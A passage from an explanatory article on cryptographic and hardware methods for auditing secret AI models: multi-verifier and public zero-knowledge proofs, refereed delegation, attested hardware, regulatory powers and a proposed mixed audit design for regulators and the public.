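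Suppose the company also commits to 6, with the line 6 + 7X, and claims that 5 × 6 = 30. The shares of 6 are 13, 20, 27, 34 and 41. Each verifier multiplies its two shares, which gives 22, 92, 38, 62 and 63. These numbers lie on the parabola 30 + 54X + 39X², whose value at X = 0 is the product, 30. Each verifier then subtracts its share of the claimed product, and together they check that the resulting curve is 0 at X = 0. In practice, they combine all the multiplications with random factors and check them together.

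A dishonest verifier may report a wrong number to save a false claim or to sabotage a true one. The number of honest verifiers needed depends on what the others should be able to find out:

- In Feta's faster protocol, fewer than a quarter of the verifiers may be dishonest. With five verifiers and one liar, the four honest points lie on a parabola and the fifth does not, so the group can identify the liar. With only four verifiers, it would notice an error but could not tell who caused it, because any three points lie on some parabola.
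- In Feta's other protocol, fewer than a third may be dishonest. The company supplies extra data so that nobody has to multiply shares. The points then lie on a straight line, and four verifiers are enough to identify one liar.
- In Yang and Wang's main protocol, fewer than half may be dishonest. With three verifiers, a point off the line shows that somebody lied, but not who did. The session then stops, so a rival with a seat in the group could block an honest company's proof without anyone knowing which member was responsible.

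Larger groups use curves of higher degree, so more verifiers must pool their shares to reconstruct a value. In a group of 100 set up to withstand 20 dishonest members, any 21 could reconstruct the company's weights. With an ordinary VOLE proof, the verifiers could not learn the weights even if they all colluded.

The cost rises slowly with the size of the group. For a circuit with a million AND gates (a basic logical operation), Baum and colleagues measured these times on one processor thread:

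| Group | Preparation | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 verifiers | 96 ms | 30 ms | 90 ms |
| 100 verifiers, up to 20 dishonest | 431 ms | 176 ms | 219 ms |

They put the speed of comparable proofs to a single verifier at about 7 million gates a second. At that rate, a company would need about 14 seconds to repeat the proof for 100 verifiers, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the shared version. Proving a much smaller circuit, which computes the hash function SHA-256 once, took about 7 milliseconds with five verifiers. It would take about 3 milliseconds with a single verifier and takes 50 with Limbo, a publicly verifiable system. Public proofs have improved considerably since 2022, and a large language model is a far bigger computation than either circuit.

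According to Baum and colleagues, Yang and Wang's protocol has not been implemented. In the protocol, the company sends each verifier a single message, and the verifiers then exchange one round of messages. On average, each verifier receives about half a field element per multiplication. Some receive hardly any data, so a group can include members with slow connections. If the proportion of dishonest verifiers stays clearly below half, the company can pack many values into one set of shares. The total traffic then stays roughly the same however large the group is.

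Because each verifier's shares are private, the company cannot simply hash its messages to get a public challenge. In Yang and Wang's protocol, it instead publishes a separate hash of the message it sends to each verifier. Each verifier checks the hash of its own message, and a hash of the whole list becomes the challenge. Yang and Wang suggest using such proofs when several agencies need to audit the same system, such as Apple's proposed tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse.

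The result convinces the honest members of the group if the number of dishonest members is below the threshold. An outsider who believes that it is can also accept the group's joint verdict. For an outsider to rely on the verdict, the members have to be known in advance and independent of one another. Five audit firms that all depend on the same client, for example, offer little more protection than one.

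### Two servers and a referee

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposes that a client give the same job to several servers. If they all return the same answer, the client accepts it. If two answers differ, the client finds the first step at which the servers disagree and carries out only that step itself. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, because that server can win a dispute against any number of dishonest ones.

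Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also describes a one-round method for computations that can run largely in parallel.

Anchuri and colleagues adapted the search to neural networks in 2026:

1. Both servers hold the model, and everyone has a commitment to its weights. Each server runs the model and numbers all the intermediate values in an order in which every value comes after the ones it depends on.
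2. Each server commits to a list. Every entry contains one value and a hash of all the values before it.
3. The referee compares the two entries in the middle. If they match, the first difference comes later. If they don't, it is there or earlier. The referee repeats this on the remaining half until it finds the first value on which the servers disagree.
4. The servers reveal the inputs and weights for that value, and the referee recalculates it.

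If the servers' lists have eight values and first differ at the sixth, the referee compares the fourth entries, which match, then the sixth, which differ, and then the fifth, which match. A billion values take about 30 comparisons. The hashes ensure that if two entries match, all the earlier values match too. Without them, the servers could give different inputs for the disputed value, and both could pass the final check.

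Each server has to run the model once and compute many hashes, but neither has to produce a proof of the whole computation. Both must use exact arithmetic, or rounding differences will make honest servers appear to disagree.

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already use this kind of search. They accept results by default and check a step only when somebody objects. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* makes the referee a smart contract, a program that runs publicly on a blockchain, so the outcome can convince anyone who believes at least one server was honest. If all the servers collude, they return the same false answer and no dispute arises.

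In a model audit, the second server could belong to a government laboratory or a rival of the company. But it would need a complete copy of the weights, which the company might give to a laboratory but probably not to a rival. The method suits models with open weights better, because anyone with enough hardware can object to a false result.

### A verifier inside attested hardware

A chip can also replace the trusted group. The verifier's program runs in a protected part of a processor that hides the program's memory even from the machine's owner. The program draws the secret number D for a VOLE proof, checks the company's messages and erases D. The chip then signs a report that identifies the program and contains the commitment to the model, the statement and the verdict.

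*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists what an outsider has to check in such a report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the program's hash must match an approved version, and the report must include a fresh value so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. In the paper, the outsider supplies this value. A beacon value could instead show later readers that the report is no older than that value.

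The auditor cannot forge the proof because it never sees D. Anyone who trusts the chip maker and whoever reviewed the program can therefore rely on the signed verdict, even though the proof was meant for one verifier. None of the people involved in the audit has to be honest, as long as they cannot break into the chip or obtain its signing key.

The paper proposes running the model inside the protected hardware, not just the verifier. This is simpler and avoids the computation a proof requires, but the company then has to load its weights into the machine. If only the verifier runs there, an attacker who breaks the protection can forge verdicts but cannot read the weights. Who keeps the machine also matters, because a company with physical access might be able to extract D during the session.

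The hardware does not prevent selective reporting either. If the program also draws the test questions, the company could run the session repeatedly and publish only the best score. A public log can expose this if the company has to enter each session before it starts.

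## Which form suits an audit that regulators and the public rely on

The company, the auditor, the regulator and the public in the example at the start need different things from the evidence.

The company wants people to believe a good score without seeing the weights, and to be able to disprove a bad score that someone else made up. The auditor must be sure of the result, and usually wants to keep its questions secret so it can reuse them. The regulator needs a record that will still convince a court after the officials who ran the audit have left. Members of the public cannot watch the test, so they need evidence that they, or an expert they choose, can check afterwards.

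People also need a way to contest a model's decisions about them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers a researcher whose grant application was scored by an agency using AI. The agency keeps its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. In the proposed system, protected hardware signs a record of each evaluation. The record contains the result, the time, and hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model and the scoring rules. On appeal, a review board can use the record to check whether the agency used the wrong model, left out part of the application or changed the score later, but not whether the application deserved a better score.

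### What regulators can already demand

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether the provider complies, if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit applicants, Article 74 entitles national authorities to the documentation and to the training and test data. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. The Act's rules take effect in stages.

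Article 78 requires these authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only data strictly necessary for their work. A zero-knowledge proof fits this rule well because it gives the regulator a result without revealing the weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also report on its catastrophic risks and on outside evaluators' role in assessing them. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they must justify the omissions and keep the full version for five years. The law gives the state no general right to test a model.

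US federal agencies can use older powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving customers. A federal official who discloses trade secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

None of these laws requires a cryptographic proof, but their secrecy rules affect which kind is useful. An official who holds a transferable proof of a confidential result may still break the law by publishing it, so the company will usually have to release any proof meant for the public.

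### Convincing only the regulator

A regulator with such powers may not need a proof that anyone else can check. In fairness audits such as Confidential-PROFITT and OATH, the company proves its claims only to an auditor, without revealing its model.

A fine for misleading information deters a company only if the regulator can tell that the information is misleading, and documents alone rarely show which weights produced a score. With a designated-verifier proof, the regulator knows that the committed model got the score. If it doubts the test, it can order another one.

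A designated-verifier proof limits the damage from a leak, so the company may agree to harsher tests. But the public has to trust the regulator, as people already do when officials approve medicines partly on the basis of confidential files.

A designated-verifier proof works less well in court. If the regulator blocks a product and the company appeals, the company can deny the audit result, because the regulator could have written the transcript itself. The regulator can prevent this by making the company sign its score during the audit, but if the signed score leaks, a newspaper can show that it came from the company.

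A designated-verifier proof is also awkward when several regulators need the result. The EU has 27 member states, and each national authority would have to run its own session or trust one in another country. The public gets no new evidence either way. A regulator that gives in to political pressure can announce a false score, and nobody outside the session can prove it wrong.

### Letting the public check

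South and colleagues designed their system for people who would otherwise have to trust a company's claims. In one of their examples, a research paper reports a high score for a model with secret weights. In another, customers of a commercial model want to know that it passed a test for racial bias and that it is the model now answering them.

They describe three ways to publish the results. The simplest is to bundle the proofs for all the individual answers. Anyone can then calculate the score and look for problems that the company did not mention. For example, a face recognition system may have a good overall score but do much better on white and male faces than on others. However, a competitor could train a copycat model on the published answers.

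The company can also combine all the proofs into one that still shows every answer, which takes more computation and offers no more privacy. The third option is a proof that reveals only the score. It keeps the answers private, but nobody can reanalyse them, and somebody has to review the code that calculates the score.

A public proof has practical advantages even for a regulator. The regulator can cite the proof without disclosing anything confidential, and authorities in other countries can reuse it.

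*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) reviews 30 papers on proof protocols and lists five properties that a proof for validating AI should have. The proof should need no interaction with the prover, need no secret setup, be short and quick to check, describe the computation in a standard form, and resist attacks by quantum computers. An ordinary VOLE session requires interaction, and its proof is usually not short. A hash-based public proof can have all five properties, although it may be short only by a loose standard.

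Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, also wants outsiders to be able to check audits. In a television interview, which SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records, she said that every check must be open and that "what AI is doing has to be verifiable". A month earlier, in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), she had proposed that developers do three things:

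1. Publish a hash of each version of a model that they put into service.
2. Run the safety tests in attested hardware, which keeps complete transcripts.
3. Deposit a copy of the model with a third party and fix in advance when it will become public, for instance once public models are already ahead on every risk that the tests track.

After the release, anyone can compare the hashes and rerun the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs can show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

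The planned release makes lying risky for the company, because people will eventually repeat the test. But the release may come too late to help anyone the model harmed, and by then the company may no longer exist to pay a fine. Someone must also judge that the weights have become safe to publish, and nobody can reverse their publication if that judgement is wrong.

### Using hardware or recomputation instead

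Attested hardware requires much less computation than a proof and can handle longer tasks. It can also hide the test questions from the company, which a proof cannot do by itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports on several methods that avoid full proofs, including recomputing a model's outputs and measuring the chips' power use. Recomputation is difficult because graphics processors can give different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with these differences.

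The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies recomputation to an agreement between rival states. Simple devices on the cables of a data centre record hashes of the traffic, and the other state receives only these hashes. It later picks some at random, and the data centre's owner must enter the matching data into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Separate computers there repeat the work and report only what both states have agreed to disclose. The draft treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice, to adopt if they mature.

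The draft relies on deterrence. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If a company could save 10 million dollars by using a cheaper model and would lose 500 million if caught, a detection chance of just over 2 per cent is enough. Random checks can achieve that at little cost.

Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation and recomputation fit a closed model badly when its provider has to convince the public. Attestation requires the public to trust the chip maker instead, and recomputation requires the weights, the hidden instructions and the random seed, none of which a customer has. A government laboratory might get all of them, but then the public would have to trust the laboratory. The path check by Anchuri and colleagues has a similar limit, since it reveals some weights to whoever runs the check.

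The argument that proofs take too much computation is also much weaker now. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. Seven months later, FlashProve proved answers from a model with 400 billion weights.

Sampling makes proofs practical even for live services. The low-trust draft calls for verification to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. A FlashProve proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much processor time as the original request. If a company limited proving to 1 per cent of its normal processor time, it could prove about one reply in every 7,200 to 9,400, or more than a thousand a day for a service that gives ten million replies a day. This works only for requests that fit FlashProve's format, so hardware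 remains the better choice for long conversations and programming tasks.

### What it costs to convince many people

Let n be the number of verifiers. Suppose that a designated session costs the company A and the verifier B, while a public proof costs the company P and each check costs C. Convincing everyone costs

n(A + B) with separate sessions, and P + nC with one public proof.

The two are equal when

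n = P / (A + B − C).

With more verifiers than that, the public proof takes less total work. If a check takes at least as much work as a whole session (C ≥ A + B), the public proof never takes less total work, however many verifiers there are.

In the earlier comparison for random forests, the public proof took 155 minutes. The designated-verifier proof took 26 minutes on the fast network and 53 on the slower one, but it has to be repeated for each verifier. The public proof therefore takes less of the company's time once there are six verifiers on the fast network or three on the slower one.

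For large language models, even a single designated-verifier session can be impractical. At 8 bytes per weight, the commitments to a model with 400 billion weights would be 3.2 terabytes, and the company would have to send them separately to each verifier. Newer protocols such as LogVOLE may remove most of this traffic.

A public audit with FlashProve would need far less data. For 1,000 requests that each fill the 1,024-token window, the costs would be:

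- **Proving:** about 2.6 hours on one H100
- **Storage:** about 19 gigabytes
- **Checking:** about 4.7 hours on 24 processor threads, if the verifier checks one proof at a time

If an H100 rents for 3 dollars an hour, producing the proofs costs about 8 dollars. Razzaq notes that the machine also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and that each verifier downloads 6.5 megabytes once per commitment.

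These figures include the prompts, and each proof in the main test covered only one new token. At the speed of the test with whole replies, the 2.6 hours would cover 1,000 answers of about 360 tokens each, which is enough for a few paragraphs but not a long conversation.

Solberg provides a way to estimate the cost for other models. FlashProve takes about 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, 1,000 requests of the same length would take about 16 hours. A thousand programming tasks of 100,000 tokens each would take about 1,600 hours and cost about $4,700 at the same price. The true cost would be higher because the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the length of the text. A regulator could afford that for an important model, so the main obstacle to proving long tasks is that FlashProve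 can't handle them yet.

If twenty organisations each check all 1,000 proofs one by one, they use 94 machine-hours in total, far more than the company uses for proving. They could instead check random samples. If 50 of the 1,000 proofs are invalid, an organisation that checks 100 at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all 50, and needs only about half an hour. Anyone who finds an invalid proof can publish its number, and others can confirm the failure in 17 seconds.

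Song's system also uses sampling inside the proof. It checks randomly chosen parts of the computation against the numbers the live service used, allowing for rounding differences. By default, it aims to detect a company that skips at least half the work. Each random check then has at least an even chance of exposing the fraud, so the chance that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A company that retries 2⁶⁴ times in private has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of succeeding. The system runs 105 checks on each of three kinds of work, or 315 in total.

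If an outside source such as a beacon supplies the random choices, 153 checks are enough for an error of about one in a million. However, a company that skips just under half the work can pass every time. Lowering the share it can skip to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation to produce the proof. The system is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof with 153 checks for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

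### When the questions are secret

An auditor may keep test questions secret because a company could train its model on them, or because they describe how to make a weapon. A public proof can still work with secret questions. The auditor publishes a commitment t to the test, and the company proves that the model with commitment c scored y on the test with commitment t. Anyone can verify the score, but outsiders cannot see whether the test was difficult or even sensible. A valid proof of a score on a badly chosen test is of very little use, as the earlier example of the 1,000 chosen requests showed.

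The company has to run the model on the test questions to produce the proof, so after one test the auditor should assume that the company knows them.

A promise to delete an auditor's private tests may not protect them. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that auditors with private tests have to trust whoever runs the model, and that "zero data retention" agreements give them no evidence of what the software does. In November 2026, after the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, the model marketplace OpenRouter stopped listing 125 services as eligible for such agreements.

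With attested hardware, the company can load encrypted weights and the auditor can load encrypted questions without either being able to read the other's data. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits of this kind, including ones with classified questions. On its own, though, this arrangement makes the score depend on the chip's security.

If the program that produces the proof runs inside the chip, the hardware can keep the weights and the questions secret while the proof protects the correctness of the score. Someone who breaks the chip could steal the weights and the questions, but a false score would still fail the public check. FlashProve's prover runs on one H100, a processor that supports protected execution, so this combination looks feasible for short tests.

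The public still has to judge the questions. If the auditor commits to them in a tree of hashes, it can publish some and keep the rest secret. If it uses a random beacon to pick 300 questions from a bank of 10,000, and critics find nothing wrong with any of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the bank is unsuitable. The auditor loses only 3 per cent of its bank. It can release the other questions when it retires them, perhaps a year later, and readers can check them against the original commitment.

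Some questions will never be safe to publish, but a jury could inspect them on the public's behalf. The jurors might be a university scientist, a member of a consumer group and an official from another country, who all agree to keep the questions secret. They would check whether the questions are relevant and the grading is fair, then sign their verdict. If the audit uses a live proof, they can also draw the challenges together. One juror may notice a flaw in the questions that the others missed, so the jury should publish dissenting opinions, without the confidential details, rather than rely on a majority vote alone.

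The score itself can reveal information. If a company publishes exact scores for two tests that differ by one question, anyone can work out how the model did on that question. For a test of dangerous abilities, the company can instead prove that the model scored below the limit without revealing the exact score.

### Choosing a form

The best choice depends on who needs to be convinced, what must stay secret, how long the evidence has to last and how much money is available.

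| Who must be convinced | What stays secret | How long the evidence lasts | Cost | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator that can repeat the test | Weights and result | Until the regulator decides | Low for small models, heavy traffic for large ones | Designated-verifier proof |
| A few agencies that don't fully trust one another | Weights and result | Several years, with a signed record | One session plus coordination | Live proof with jointly drawn challenges |
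| The public, with open questions | Weights | Many years | A few GPU-hours per 1,000 short questions | Public proof of every answer |
| The public, with secret questions | Weights and questions | Many years | Higher, because experts must review the scoring circuit and the questions | Public proof of the score, plus a jury |
| Anyone, for long tasks | Weights and questions | As long as readers trust the chip | Little more than running the model | Attested hardware |
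| Rival states | Weights and customer data | As long as both sides can inspect the site | Guarded buildings and separate computers | Recomputation of random samples |

An audit for both a regulator and the public fits several rows of the table. The regulator needs to see details that the public must not see, and the public needs evidence that does not depend on the regulator. A single proof cannot easily meet both needs, but a combination of proofs can.

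### A mixed design

Suppose the regulator will approve the model only if it gives dangerous answers to at most 10 of 1,000 harmful requests. The audit could work as follows:

1. The company enters a commitment to its weights in a public log.
2. The regulator publishes the limit, the grading rules and a commitment to its bank of questions. A jury has already inspected the bank.
3. A random beacon selects 1,000 questions, which the model answers inside attested hardware.
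4. The regulator grades the answers in confidence, with the jury watching, and publishes a signed commitment to the grades.
5. The company publishes a proof that the committed model gave these answers to the selected questions, and that the committed grades mark at most 10 of them as dangerous. The program that produces this proof runs in the same protected hardware, so the company doesn't see the questions.
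6. After approval, the regulator and customers can demand proofs of randomly chosen live replies. The regulator releases questions as it retires them.

If the company fails the test, it cannot produce the proof in step 5 and the regulator does not approve the model. The regulator can keep the details of the failure confidential, and the company can improve the model and retake the test with new questions. The regulator cannot approve a failing model unless it falsifies the grades in front of the jury.

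The company is also protected, because a regulator that wanted to block the product unfairly would have to record false grades, and the company could challenge them before an appeal board with access to the answers.

The design works without designated-verifier proofs because the regulator can check the publicly verifiable proof. Designated-verifier proofs are still useful before the official audit, when a company wants to show the regulator early results without creating a record that could embarrass it later. They also suit smaller models, such as decision trees for credit scoring, if only one authority needs the answer.

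Developers have not yet built every part of this system for large models. FlashProve proves individual answers, so someone would have to add a circuit that hides the questions, links the answers to their grades and counts the dangerous answers. Until then, a regulator could require public proofs for short, published questions and use attested hardware for secret ones. For long tasks, it would have to rely on attested hardware alone.

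The rules should also say what happens when a proof is missing or fails. The low-trust draft warns that a mismatch doesn't reveal whether someone cheated or a machine malfunctioned. Companies will reject a system that treats every fault as fraud, but cheats will blame their machines if every fault is excusable. The rules could first let the company produce the proof again, then require it to show the regulator the intermediate values, and finally require it to admit inspectors.

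Rounding differences can also stop an honest company from proving a live reply. Song warns that, over many requests, the pattern of these failures can reveal information about the hidden computation. For the official test, the company can avoid these failures by taking the answers from the same rounded model that the proof covers.

All these checks apply only to models the company has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared uses of computing power as a separate task. It suggests network monitors and power sensors, as well as staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need the least preparation. An employee can reveal that the company secretly runs another model for some customers, which no proof about the approved model would show.
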